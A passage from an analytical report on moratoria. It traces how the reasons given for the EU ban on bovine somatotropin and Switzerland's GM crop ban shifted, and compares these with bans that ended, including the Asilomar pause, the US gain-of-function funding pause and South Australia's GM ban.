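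*Council Decision of 10 February 1992 amending Decision 90/218/EEC* (1992) has more specific recitals. The ministers wanted better data on animal health and welfare, and further thought about "consistency with other Community policies". BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that the second point referred to a Commission report, which had warned the ministers that extra milk might not fit the Common Agricultural Policy, the Community's system of farm support, and that dairy sales might fall sharply. The Council had therefore stated both welfare and economic reasons, if only briefly, before any European committee had ruled on the products.

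The ministers adopted the first two extensions five or six weeks after the previous end date had passed, so the expiry dates evidently put less pressure on them to decide than one might expect.

### The veterinary committee's opinion

In January 1993 Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, told Parliament that the national Medicines Commission had found that BST products from Lilly and Monsanto met all three tests. According to Hansard, he said he could not license them while the moratorium lasted. Biotechnology products also had to go before the Committee for Veterinary Medicinal Products, made up of representatives of the member states and the European Commission.

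That committee gave its opinion the same month. Van Berkum and colleagues date it to 29 January, while the European Commission's *Report on Public Health Aspects of the Use of Bovine Somatotrophin* (1999) lists the committee's documents under 23 January. The committee declared BST safe for humans and animals after considering the main worry about human health, that BST might raise the milk's level of insulin-like growth factor 1, a protein that makes cells multiply. According to van Berkum and colleagues, human health then played no part in the discussions that led to the 1994 extension.

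The opinion only partly satisfied the stated condition. The committee was the official body for answering the questions that arise under medicines law, and its opinion answered them. But the ministers had never promised to lift the ban if the committee approved BST, and in 1991 they had expressly treated approval and the ban as separate matters. In 1992 they had also asked for representative results on welfare, and a committee could regard welfare as a wider question than whether a drug is safe for animals.

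### Milk quotas and the 1994 extension

In 1993 the Commission proposed prohibiting BST for as long as milk quotas lasted. Ministers extended the ban by only one year, and agreed to use the time to consider a long-term prohibition and American experience with BST. The hormone went on sale in the United States in February 1994. In December 1994 ministers accepted the Commission's date of 31 December 1999, which van Berkum and colleagues give as the end of the quota system.

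Because quotas limit how much milk a farmer may sell, a farmer who uses BST cannot sell more milk but can keep fewer cows. If each cow gives 10 to 15 per cent more milk, a farm with 40 cows, the Dutch average at the time, can fill its quota with about 35 or 36. The Commission expected farmers to send the surplus cows to slaughter, which would disrupt the beef market. It also expected farms with large quotas to benefit most, which would concentrate milk production in regions that already farmed intensively.

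The Commission's other main reason was that consumers disliked BST so much that they would buy less milk and beef, and it thought no labelling system could restore their trust. Van Berkum and colleagues conclude that the Council mainly considered these social and economic issues, and that uncertainty about cows' health was a further argument for the ban.

Britain and Denmark voted against the extension, according to the Council of the European Union's *Meetings and press releases 12-22 December 1994* (1994). The ministers decided by qualified majority, a weighted vote in which the two countries together had 13 of the 76 votes and needed 23 to block a proposal. Supporters of the ban therefore had to assemble a large majority at every deadline, and they did so even after the veterinary committee had approved BST.

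The ministers also ordered more research. Member states could run limited practical tests on farms, and independent scientists would assess the effects of BST, particularly on mastitis, a painful inflammation of the udder. This research could not have removed the economic reasons for the ban, because the milk quotas would have remained even if every treated cow had stayed healthy.

### The dispute over a fourth hurdle

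Critics of the ban objected that BST had met three criteria and that ministers had then added a fourth, whether society or the economy needed the product. The British government told Parliament in February 1994 that all the advisory bodies had cleared BST and that it was "inappropriate to introduce fresh criteria", according to Hansard. It thought the market should decide whether BST had a role.

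The critics' strongest argument is about predictability. A company can design trials to show that a drug is safe and effective, but it can't use them to predict whether ministers will want to reduce milk production in five years. Van Berkum and colleagues cite an observer who found Europe's approval procedures for such products extremely confusing and even contradictory. Both sides saw BST as a test case for agricultural biotechnology, so the uncertainty also mattered to companies outside the dairy industry.

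Britain did not rely only on the three tests either. According to Hansard, a minister said in December 1993 that the decision should rest on them but also take account of trade, European research industries and the competitiveness of farming. These are economic considerations too, though they favour approval. Anyone who would count competitiveness needs to explain why the survival of small farms should be excluded.

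Defenders of a broader test replied that safety had never been the only public question about BST. People also worried about who would gain from it, how farmers would treat their animals and what intensive dairying would do to the countryside. The European Commission's report on public health helps this argument. It assigns the assessment of risks to science and the management of risks to politics, where decision-makers may consider consumers' concerns and whether one group bears the risks while another gets the benefits. On this view, the ministers still had a decision to make after the veterinary committee had advised them about safety.

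Leaving the matter to the market would also have been difficult. Van Berkum and colleagues explain that no test could distinguish the milk of treated cows from that of untreated cows, and that the labelling rules then under discussion would not have covered milk from treated cows. Dairies could have labelled milk from untreated herds and kept records to prove it, as some American states allowed. Without such labels, farmers could have decided whether to use BST, but shoppers would not have known which milk was produced with it.

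The Council used farm policy to stop companies from selling BST, which had passed the three tests in medicines law, instead of adding a fourth test of need to that law. This probably made approval less predictable than a formal fourth test would have, because with a formal test companies would at least have known what they had to prove.

### The 1999 welfare report

The farm tests that the ministers allowed in 1994 seem to have produced nothing. No trials were under way in any member state in February 1996, according to Hansard, and by 1999 the Commission had received no information about any. McDougal reported in *BST official probes hampered* that the manufacturers gave Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council a summary that found no welfare grounds for refusing approval, but denied it the raw data.

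The EU's Scientific Committee on Animal Health and Animal Welfare adopted its report on 10 March 1999. The committee's 18 members unanimously concluded that farmers should not use BST, according to *Committee votes for ban on BST*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. They found that BST increases the risk of clinical mastitis, the kind with visible symptoms, and lengthens its treatment. They also found that it causes more foot and leg disorders, can impair reproduction and can produce severe reactions at the injection site.

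The Council cited these findings without figures when it made the ban permanent. An expert panel of the Canadian Veterinary Medical Association estimated that BST increased the risk of clinical mastitis by about 25 per cent. If 20 cows in a herd of 100 would otherwise get the disease, 25 would get it with BST. *Effects of Sustained Release Bovine Somatotropin (Sometribove) on Animal Health*, a study of commercial herds, found no effect on mastitis and only a slight increase in foot disorders, though treated cows needed more medication for problems other than mastitis.

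Declan O'Brien, who represented veterinary drug companies in Ireland, called the scientific committee's findings a further sign that EU decisions were political. He pointed out that the veterinary medicines committee had found BST "perfectly safe", according to The Irish Times' *EU scientific committee casts doubt on safety of injected hormone*. Monsanto's spokesman said there was a risk of increased mastitis, but farmers could manage it with care.

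The two committees may have disagreed less about the facts than about how much harm was acceptable. A regulator can approve a drug that makes mastitis somewhat more common if farmers can detect and treat it, but the welfare committee was judging a drug that did nothing for the cow. By 1999 the law on farm animals also favoured the welfare committee's approach. A 1998 directive prohibited giving animals any substance, other than to treat or prevent disease, unless studies or established experience had shown that it did not harm their health or welfare. Under that rule, supporters of BST had to show that it was harmless, and conflicting studies were not enough.

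The Council of the European Union relied on this rule and on the welfare report in its *Council Decision of 17 December 1999 concerning the placing on the market* (1999), which took effect on 1 January 2000. The recitals do not mention milk quotas, consumer resistance or human health. Companies may still make BST in the EU for export. The European Commission noted in its *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the placing on the market* that the ban would not affect dairy imports.

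### New evidence or a replacement reason

Concern about the welfare of treated cows predated 1999, as did some of the evidence. British advisers had examined metabolic stress, disease and fertility in treated cows by December 1987, according to Hansard, and the Council had mentioned welfare in its 1992 recitals. *The Impacts of Climate Change Mitigation Strategies on Animal Welfare* cites studies from 1990 and 1992 that linked BST to mastitis, and one from 1994 that did not. Van Berkum and colleagues wrote in 1996 that most studies had found no harm, and that part of the difficulty was that cows get more mastitis anyway when they give more milk. The committee added a unanimous judgement on a question that had divided researchers for years.

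Britain's change of position is the best sign that this judgement mattered. In January 1995 its government was still telling Parliament that BST posed no hazard to animal health or welfare, according to Hansard. The Farmer's Guardian (1999) reported that Britain asked the EU to extend the ban in October 1999, after its Veterinary Products Committee had linked BST to mastitis, lameness and loss of body condition. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in 1997, so politics may have contributed, but Britain had opposed the ban on scientific grounds and now had scientific advice supporting the ban.

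For the governments that had voted for the ban in 1994, the welfare report looks more like a replacement reason. They had kept BST off the market when the official scientific opinion was favourable, and would probably have done so again. In October 1999 David Byrne, the commissioner for consumer affairs, said that the scientific advice "confirms the need for the ban" of the past decade (Reuters, 1999). But during that decade the veterinary committee had approved BST, and ministers had extended the ban mainly for economic reasons.

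The welfare findings probably affected how long the ban could last more than whether it survived 1999. A ban justified by milk quotas would have been hard to defend after the quotas ended in 2015, but a justification based on the suffering of cows has no such time limit.

The expiry dates made the changes in the ban's justification visible, though they did not end the ban. At each deadline the Commission had to draft a proposal, the European Parliament gave an opinion, and ministers had to reach a qualified majority on a text that stated its reasons. Opponents knew which reasons to attack and how many votes they needed. The 1999 decision has no end date, so it has stayed in force without renewal.

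## Switzerland's repeatedly extended moratorium on genetically modified crops

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters banned the commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops for five years. Parliament has since extended the ban five times, and it now runs until the end of 2030. Like the European ban on BST, it lapses unless lawmakers renew it. Within days of the vote, the Swiss government commissioned a research programme on the risks and benefits of these crops, so we can see what lawmakers did once the scientists had reported.

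### What voters decided in 2005

The ban began as a popular initiative, a proposal to amend the constitution that goes to a national vote if 100,000 citizens sign it. The Greens, environmental and consumer groups and the farmers' union backed it. The adopted text, published by the federal chancellery (Bundeskanzlei, 2006), contains no reason for the ban and no description of what had to be learned before it could end. The ban applied to growing GM plants and keeping GM farm animals in Switzerland. Companies could still import approved GM food and feed, and scientists could run field trials.

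Both sides set out their reasons in the Bundesrat's *Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2005), the government's official voter booklet. The initiative's committee argued that farmers could market GM-free food as a mark of quality, and that consumers trusted Swiss food to be free of genetic engineering. It also blamed GM farming in the United States for rising chemical use and for harm to butterflies and bees. Supporters in Parliament added that a pause would give time to settle open questions.

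The government recommended that voters reject the initiative. Under the Gene Technology Act, in force since 2004, a GM plant already had to pass years of tests in the laboratory and the field before anyone could grow it. Nobody had applied for approval, and the tests would probably take as long as the ban, so the government expected the ban to have almost no practical effect. The National Council, the lower house, split 92 to 92 before its president cast the deciding vote against the initiative. Voters accepted it with 55.7 per cent in favour and a majority in every canton.

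The Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2009), its message to Parliament on the first extension, lists four aims of the initiative's sponsors: to let Swiss farmers position themselves as GM-free producers, to respect the public's dislike of GM food, to gain time for research, and to gain time to write good rules for protecting conventional farming. The research and the rules could be finished, but the first two aims have no natural end, because GM-free status can benefit farmers for as long as customers want it.

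Hirter and Linder (2005), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, surveyed voters shortly after the vote. Of those who had voted yes, 41 per cent gave opposition to genetic engineering as their first reason, 25 per cent said the technology was still too uncertain, and 17 per cent saw no need for it in farming. If the 25 per cent had voted no instead, the yes share would have fallen to about 42 per cent. Thirteen per cent of no voters had misread the question and meant to vote against genetic engineering. Counting them as yes voters would have raised that share to only about 47.5 per cent.

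The initiative therefore seems to have needed the votes of people who wanted to wait for more research. But voters could give two reasons, and many of those who called the technology uncertain may also have distrusted it. Nobody knows how many of them would have accepted GM crops after a favourable report.

### National Research Programme 59

Five days after the vote, the government commissioned National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59), the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*. According to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists*, researchers launched 30 projects between 2007 and 2011, at a cost of about 12 million Swiss francs. Eleven examined the environmental risks of GM wheat, maize and strawberries.

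The scientists studied whether GM strawberries crossed with other plants, how genes spread from GM wheat, and how GM maize affected soil organisms. ETH Zurich, a federal technical university, and the University of Zurich conducted outdoor trials of GM wheat and of hybrids between GM wheat and a wild grass. The trials began near Zurich in 2008. A legal appeal delayed those at Pully, in western Switzerland, until 2009. Other projects dealt with the distances needed between GM and conventional fields, the costs and benefits of GM farming, the law, and the reasons for consumers' scepticism.

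The programme's leaders presented the results on 28 August 2012. According to AgroPages' *Study shows GM plants pose low risk* (2012), the field researchers found no harm to beneficial organisms, microorganisms or soil fertility, and the programme revealed no risk to human health or the environment. The economic conclusion was that the GM plants then available offered Swiss farmers almost no benefit, although plants with more suitable properties might change that.

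Reporters sometimes overstated the safety finding. TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians* gave it as "no risk of any kind". Failing to find harm in eleven projects on three crops over a few years does not rule it out for every GM plant. The campaign group SAG called the final report biased, and Informationsdienst Gentechnik's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012) fairly pointed out that the programme had not evaluated long-term risks. The title's claim about industry data is harder to accept for the programme as a whole, since universities had run their own field trials.

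### Five extensions

| Decision | Ban to last until | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005, popular vote | 27 November 2010 | A GM-free image for Swiss farming, public dislike of GM food, time for research and rules |
| March 2010 | 27 November 2013 | Scientists had to finish NRP 59, officials had to write rules for growing both kinds of crop, and nobody urgently needed GM crops |
| March 2013 | 27 November 2017 | The public disliked GM crops, and GM-free farming was a mark of quality |
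| June 2017 | 31 December 2021 | The same two reasons |
| Spring 2022 | 31 December 2025 | Data on gene-edited plants were lacking, legal questions were open, EU rules might change, and the two earlier reasons still applied |
| June 2025 | 31 December 2030 | Lawmakers needed time for a separate law on new breeding techniques |

The first extension was the most closely tied to the research. The government wanted scientists to complete NRP 59 "without excessive political pressure" and expected their overall report in mid-2012. EKAH, the federal ethics committee on biotechnology, later recalled that the results were meant to be a basis for deciding what to do about GM plants. By 2010 the government had therefore given the ban a stated condition, regardless of what voters had intended in 2005.

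The condition also had a legal part. When GM and conventional plants cross, the conventional farmer's harvest also counts as genetically modified. If it contains more than a set trace of GM material, the farmer has to label it and may lose income, which is a particular risk for organic farms. The government therefore planned detailed rules for growing both kinds of crop side by side, which officials call "coexistence". The rules would cover the distance between fields, separate handling of the harvests, and records of who was growing what. In the consultation before the first extension, farmers' and environmental groups insisted that Parliament not lift the ban until there was a workable way to achieve coexistence.

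All the cantons supported the extension to 2013, though some asked that it be the last and that permanent rules then return. A month after NRP 59 reported, the Swiss Farmers' Association said it did not oppose GM plants in principle but wanted the ban to run until 2017, according to GMWatch's *Swiss farmers want GM ban extended* (2012). Parliament agreed to that date in March 2013. In a later explanatory report, the Swiss government wrote that Parliament had done so "although" NRP 59 had found no environmental risks specific to GM farming.

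In 2013 lawmakers also ordered the government to write the coexistence rules while the ban lasted. *Legal bases and requirements*, a timeline from the federal environment office (BAFU), records that the government planned a further extension to 2021 and, in June 2016, proposed confining GM crops to designated areas. Parliament approved the extension but clearly rejected the rules. It then deleted the order to write them, according to the government's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021).

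Parliament had asked for rules on separating genetically modified crops from other crops, then voted them down. Lawmakers may have had practical doubts about these rules, since four cantons had already stressed that Swiss farms are small, which makes it difficult to keep fields apart. But if parliament had still wanted to solve the problem, it would probably have asked for another plan. After 2017 the government had no order to prepare for the end of the ban, even though the ban was still temporary in law.

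### Gene-edited plants and the current bills

In 2012, the year NRP 59 reported, scientists showed that they could reprogramme CRISPR/Cas9, a mechanism from bacteria, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Older genetic engineering inserts foreign genes at random places. Laboratories can look for the distinctive sequence this leaves, and their tests are 99.9 per cent reliable. Gene editing may leave only a small change that might also have arisen by natural mutation or ordinary breeding, and standard tests cannot show whether editing caused it.

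The government gave gene editing as a main reason for the fourth extension. It said that scientists had too little data to assess the effects of gene-edited plants, and that inspectors could not reliably trace them, which would make it hard to label food and give consumers a choice. It refused to exempt the plants from the Gene Technology Act. The Act's exemption for older methods, which use chemicals or radiation to cause mutations, depends on a long record of safe use that gene editing did not yet have. The government also wanted to see what the European Union would do, since Switzerland gets much of its seed from there.

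NRP 59 had not answered these new questions, but they concern gene-edited plants and do little to justify keeping the ban on the older kind of GM crop. The ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* reported that in 2022 both chambers ordered the government to propose, by mid-2024, a way to approve plants from new breeding techniques according to their risk. The government published a draft in March 2025, with an explanatory report in BAFU's *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* (2025). The draft offered a cautious route to market for the newer plants, about which the government had said it lacked data, while GM crops of the kind NRP 59 had studied stayed under the moratorium.

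The delay led to the fifth extension. A National Council committee proposed two more years, to the end of 2027, so that the ban would not expire before Parliament had dealt with the new law. The government asked for five. The business federation economiesuisse called this the low point of the story and accused the government of dragging out the reform in *Gentech Moratorium Bundesrat schiesst über das Ziel hinaus*. The National Council nevertheless approved the five-year extension by 153 votes to 42 with one abstention, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). Swissinfo reported that nobody in the upper house voted against it. The moratorium now expires at the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* by the federal biosafety committee (EFBS).

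The Swiss government had planned to send the bill on new breeding techniques to Parliament in 2026. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved the EU's new rules (APA-OTS, *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden*, 2026). According to Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*, the EU will treat plants like conventional ones if they have a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also produce. Companies must label the seed of these plants but not the food. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and approval. Swiss industry groups welcomed the decision, while opponents of GM food feared that unlabelled imports would leave shoppers unable to tell what they were eating, but both wanted Switzerland to act.

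Opponents had tried to take the matter back to voters with an initiative called "For GMO-free food", which would have required labels and a full risk assessment for every genetically engineered organism. They began collecting signatures in September 2024. In its signature sheet, *Für gentechnikfreie Lebensmittel* (2025), the Social Democratic Party (SP) told voters that the effects of GM organisms were still uncertain and that consumers needed freedom of choice.

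The campaigners submitted the initiative on 27 February 2026 with a claimed 137,000 supporters, but a recount found only about 96,200 valid signatures. On 18 June the Federal Chancellery declared that the initiative had failed, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*. The committee said that local authorities had certified at least 5,000 more valid signatures, and filed a criminal complaint over their disappearance. The initiative will not go to a vote unless that dispute revives it.

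### Whether the research answered the question

The Swiss Academies of Sciences opposed the first extension before NRP 59 had finished. They thought the Gene Technology Act was strict enough and that a moratorium would harm Swiss research without improving safety. This argument is hard to answer on safety grounds alone, because without the ban each GM plant would still have needed its own approval, and by 2009 nobody had applied to sell GM seed in Switzerland.

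The results of NRP 59 gave critics of the moratorium another argument. In the consultation on the fourth extension, the federal biosafety committee and Agroscope, the government's agricultural research centre, opposed keeping the ban. *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel*, a policy brief from the University of St. Gallen, argues that lawmakers must reconsider the moratorium because scientists are increasingly certain that GM plants are no riskier than conventionally bred ones.

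The academies, the universities and the National Science Foundation, which had run NRP 59, took no position on the fourth extension, remarking that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. They may have meant this as a criticism, but defenders of the ban could accept it as accurate, because they had never relied on safety arguments alone. The committee's first arguments in the 2005 booklet were about farmers and consumers, and Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei (2025), the alliance of GM-free groups, still calls GM-free farming a selling point that Switzerland should not give up. South Australia's government defended a ban on GM crops on similar commercial grounds.

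Coleman Brantschen, who studied the 2005 initiative, found two camps with opposing values and interests. Business groups objected to the state creating a GM-free market by prohibition. Farmers', consumer and environmental groups thought that only a ban would make the GM-free claim credible and protect consumers' choice. The argument about choice is the weaker one, because a ban on growing GM crops denies consumers Swiss-grown GM food. In Hirter and Linder's survey, 84 per cent of yes voters agreed that consumers should be free to choose between GM and other food. Supporters could reply that uncontrolled mixing would take away the GM-free option, but Parliament rejected the coexistence rules that were meant to prevent such mixing.

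The Swiss ban only partly fits the idea of rationale drift. Waiting for research was a recorded reason for the ban in 2005 and a leading one in 2010. After the scientists reported in 2012, Parliament kept the ban for other reasons, but the sponsors had put those reasons first from the start. For many supporters, then, the end of the research only made an old motive easier to see. Drift is more plausible among people who backed the initiative because they wanted to wait for the science. There were enough of them to decide the 2005 vote, but nobody asked them again in 2012.

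### What the expiry dates changed

The Swiss ban lapses unless majorities in both chambers of parliament extend it, so its survival is not due to inertia or to a minority blocking repeal. At the IWC, by contrast, a little over a quarter of the votes can keep the whaling ban in force. Support for the Swiss ban has grown since the research ended. The National Council was evenly split in 2005, but in 2025 the yes side had 78 per cent of the votes cast for or against. The right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed the extension in the 2009 consultation but supported the one proposed in 2021.

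As with BST, the reasons for the ban changed despite regular votes, but the votes made the changes visible. The government recorded that Parliament had extended the ban despite the findings of NRP 59. If most lawmakers had cared only about the risks that the scientists studied, they could have let the ban lapse in 2013 without having to repeal it.

Expiry dates may also encourage lawmakers to look for temporary reasons to extend the moratorium. They were waiting for research in 2010, for data on gene editing in 2022, and for a new law in 2025. These gaps were real, but the wish for GM-free farming is not temporary, and it would be more honest to defend it as a lasting policy. A short extension lets people who want a permanent ban and people who want only a few more years vote together without settling their disagreement.

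Swiss voters put the moratorium in the constitution in 2005, before NRP 59 had begun. From 2010 onwards, Parliament extended it through ordinary legislation. Opponents could have forced a popular vote on any extension by collecting 50,000 signatures, but they never did, so the 2005 vote was the only one on the moratorium.

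## Three moratoria that ended, and what was different about them

The bans on commercial whaling, BST and Swiss GM crops are still in force. Three other moratoria ended, even though some people had wider objections to the activities and wanted the bans to continue. Biologists paused certain genetic experiments for seven months in 1974 and 1975. The US government stopped funding some virus research from 2014 to 2017. South Australia banned GM crops for about seventeen years, then allowed them everywhere except on one island.

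### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made this easy, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy turned to Paul Berg of Stanford University. Berg had postponed one of his own experiments in 1971, after a colleague warned him against putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

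Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in the journal *Science* in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists were to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread", so either better knowledge or adequate containment would meet the condition. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

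The committee could not enforce any of this, and it admitted that its concern was about potential, not demonstrated, risks. Researchers still universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting from tape recordings and interviews. Fredrickson directed the NIH when it wrote its guidelines, so he is not a neutral historian, but he records the disagreements in detail. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the moratorium without the detailed restrictions a working group had just proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

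Scientists had not learned much about the hazards in that time. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that nothing was known about whether microbes carrying DNA from animals or plants could infect higher organisms. But the conference participants had a new idea about containment, which was to use weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on the idea. One group stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus on paper by morning.

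On the last day, Brenner asked the room to vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. The full statement then passed with four or five votes against. Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter, opposed it. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

On a strict reading, the scientists ended the pause before meeting either half of its condition. They had not evaluated the hazards, and most of the safer organisms did not exist yet. This is nearly the opposite of rationale drift. To make up for what they did not know, they proposed four levels of containment and matched each kind of experiment to a level. They also kept a short list of experiments on hold, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and with toxin genes.

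The next day, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The permanent guidelines followed in July 1976. They graded laboratories from P1, with ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and showers on exit. They also graded the bacteria by how likely they were to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle grade, about one in 100 million could be expected to survive. The NIH paid for most of this research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money. It did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978.

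The interim rules let American biologists go back to work while officials were still drafting the guidelines, so a dispute over the guidelines could not prolong the pause. This is an important difference from whaling, where the Revised Management Procedure had to wait for the rest of the Revised Management Scheme.

### The objections left out at Asilomar

On the third day, participants received an open letter from a group called Science for the People. Its signatories included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. They did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate this work wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger say. This would have added a condition, because the 1974 letter had mentioned only hazards. The conference never formally discussed it.

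Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, gives an eyewitness account of how the agenda stayed so narrow. Dworkin, a law professor, was one of four lawyers among some 140 scientists. The organisers ignored audience questions about public policy or ruled them out of order until Wednesday evening, when three of the lawyers had twenty minutes each. The only policy point that scientists kept making was that they must avoid outside control. At half past eight on Thursday they received a 2,500-word statement and had to finish with it by noon. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the group.

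Dworkin found all this hard to believe, but he did not think the organisers had behaved badly. They had restrained their own research and invited both the press and their opponents. The most vocal opponents chose to stay away, which he suspected was a sensible tactic, because coming and losing would have made the result look more legitimate.

In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) replied to critics that ethical and legal questions were left out deliberately, because there was too little time and the engineering of plants, animals and people seemed too speculative to discuss. This is a fairly strong defence of how the pause ended. The reason given in the letter for waiting was a possible danger to health, and it would have been odd to keep scientists waiting for a debate about genetically engineering humans, which nobody could yet do.

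The case for Asilomar as a way to make policy is weaker. Shobita Parthasarathy argues in a 2025 editorial, summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), that the meeting reinforced the idea that only people with the relevant scientific expertise should guide the rules for a controversial technology. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks that such self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but has led to distrust. That is plausible but hard to test, since distrust might have grown just as much after a more open meeting. Berg and Singer themselves name one lasting drawback. Because the early debate was mostly about the technique's novelty, agencies went on to judge GM plants by special criteria, which Berg and Singer consider scientifically indefensible.

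The wider objections persisted. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings and town meetings, bills in Congress and the states, and attempts to stop the research in court. But researchers had already resumed work, so opponents needed a majority to pass a new ban, whereas they would only have had to prevent the pause from ending if it had still been in force. Congress never passed a restrictive law. Twenty years later, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and the technology had caused no documented harm to public health.

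### The American funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the White House announced that federal agencies would stop giving new money to experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers who already had grants for such work, usually called "gain-of-function" research, to stop voluntarily. Supporters say the research helps scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, while opponents think an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic. Several safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer had made the opponents' concern harder to dismiss.

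The government said at the start what had to happen before funding could resume. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, would advise on how to assess the risks and benefits. The assessment would then be carried out, the National Academies would hold public meetings, and the board would recommend a policy for the government to adopt.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific did the assessment, and the board made its recommendations in May 2016. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on what kind of review agencies would have to set up before they could lift the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services published its review framework on 19 December 2017, and the NIH ended the pause the same day. The pause had lasted three years and two months, including nineteen months after the board's recommendations.

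This pause had no expiry date, so the money would have stayed frozen if the department had never published a framework. Its supporters had the same advantage that opponents of whaling get from a lack of agreement. But officials do not seem to have adopted new reasons for the pause during the delay. A change of administration in January 2017 probably explains some of that delay. The agencies also wanted to be able to fund the work again, and they did not need a vote from anyone who opposed it.

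The conditions were easy to check because each was a document or a meeting, but they could be met without settling whether the experiments were safe. Neither the assessment nor the framework established that they were. The framework set up a panel to review risky proposals one at a time and ask whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could give the same answer, and whether the work was ethically justifiable. Ethical objections became a possible reason to refuse a particular project rather than a reason to prolong the pause. Critics still complained that the reviews covered too little research and that the panel worked in secret.

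On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that again suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order covered a broader range of research than the 2014 pause, which applied to three viruses. It also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considered inadequate. In July the NIH suspended dozens of projects.

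A new government made this new decision openly, after a pandemic that the president believed had started in a laboratory, so it does not count as drift in the earlier pause. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the existing oversight policy, and the suspension was to last at least until they did. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. The order set no consequence for missing it, so the suspension continued.

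### South Australia's search for a price premium

South Australia banned the growing and transport of GM food crops in 2003, when GM canola, an oilseed, was about to become legal in Australia. Under the national Gene Technology Act, a federal regulator decides whether a GM crop is safe for people and the environment. States may impose or keep restrictions on an approved crop only to protect trade and markets, so the closed list of permitted grounds has a single entry.

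The stated purpose of South Australia's moratorium on GM crops was to allow time to find out whether they would cause other farmers to lose customers. A parliamentary committee wanted the industry to guarantee first that it could keep GM and non-GM grain separate from the field to the buyer. In 2007 the state's own advisory committee recommended lifting the ban everywhere except Kangaroo Island. The Labor government rejected that advice in 2008, extended the ban again in 2014, and in 2017 extended it until 2025.

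The Liberal Party won South Australia's March 2018 election after promising an independent review of the state's moratorium on GM food crops. It appointed Kym Anderson, an economist at the University of Adelaide, and told him to leave health and the environment to the federal agencies. *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium* (Anderson, 2019) looked for evidence that the ban brought in money.

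If importers valued the state's GM-free status, they should have paid more for its grain. Anderson found that buyers do pay more for non-GM canola, but farmers can earn that premium without a statewide ban. At the port of Kwinana in Western Australia, which allows GM crops, non-GM canola sold for an average of 32 Australian dollars more per tonne than GM canola between 2011 and 2018, or about 6 per cent. Farmers there got the higher price by keeping their non-GM grain separate.

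Anderson tested this more directly by comparing states, using an existing study of the prices farmers received at the main ports. Wheat, barley and canola fetched no more in South Australia than in Victoria or Western Australia, and if anything slightly less, so the premium was paid for the grain regardless of which state it came from.

His figures on market access are less convincing. Between 2012 and 2017 South Australia sent on average 72 per cent of its canola exports to the European Union, which has strict rules on GM food. Western Australia and New South Wales, which grow GM canola, sent 71 and 69 per cent, so Anderson concluded that European buyers did not discriminate between states. He did not discuss Victoria, which also grows GM canola and sent only 56 per cent. The yearly shares vary so much, from 42 to 96 per cent for South Australia alone, that they are weak evidence. They do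 show that a state can grow GM canola and still send most of its canola exports to Europe.

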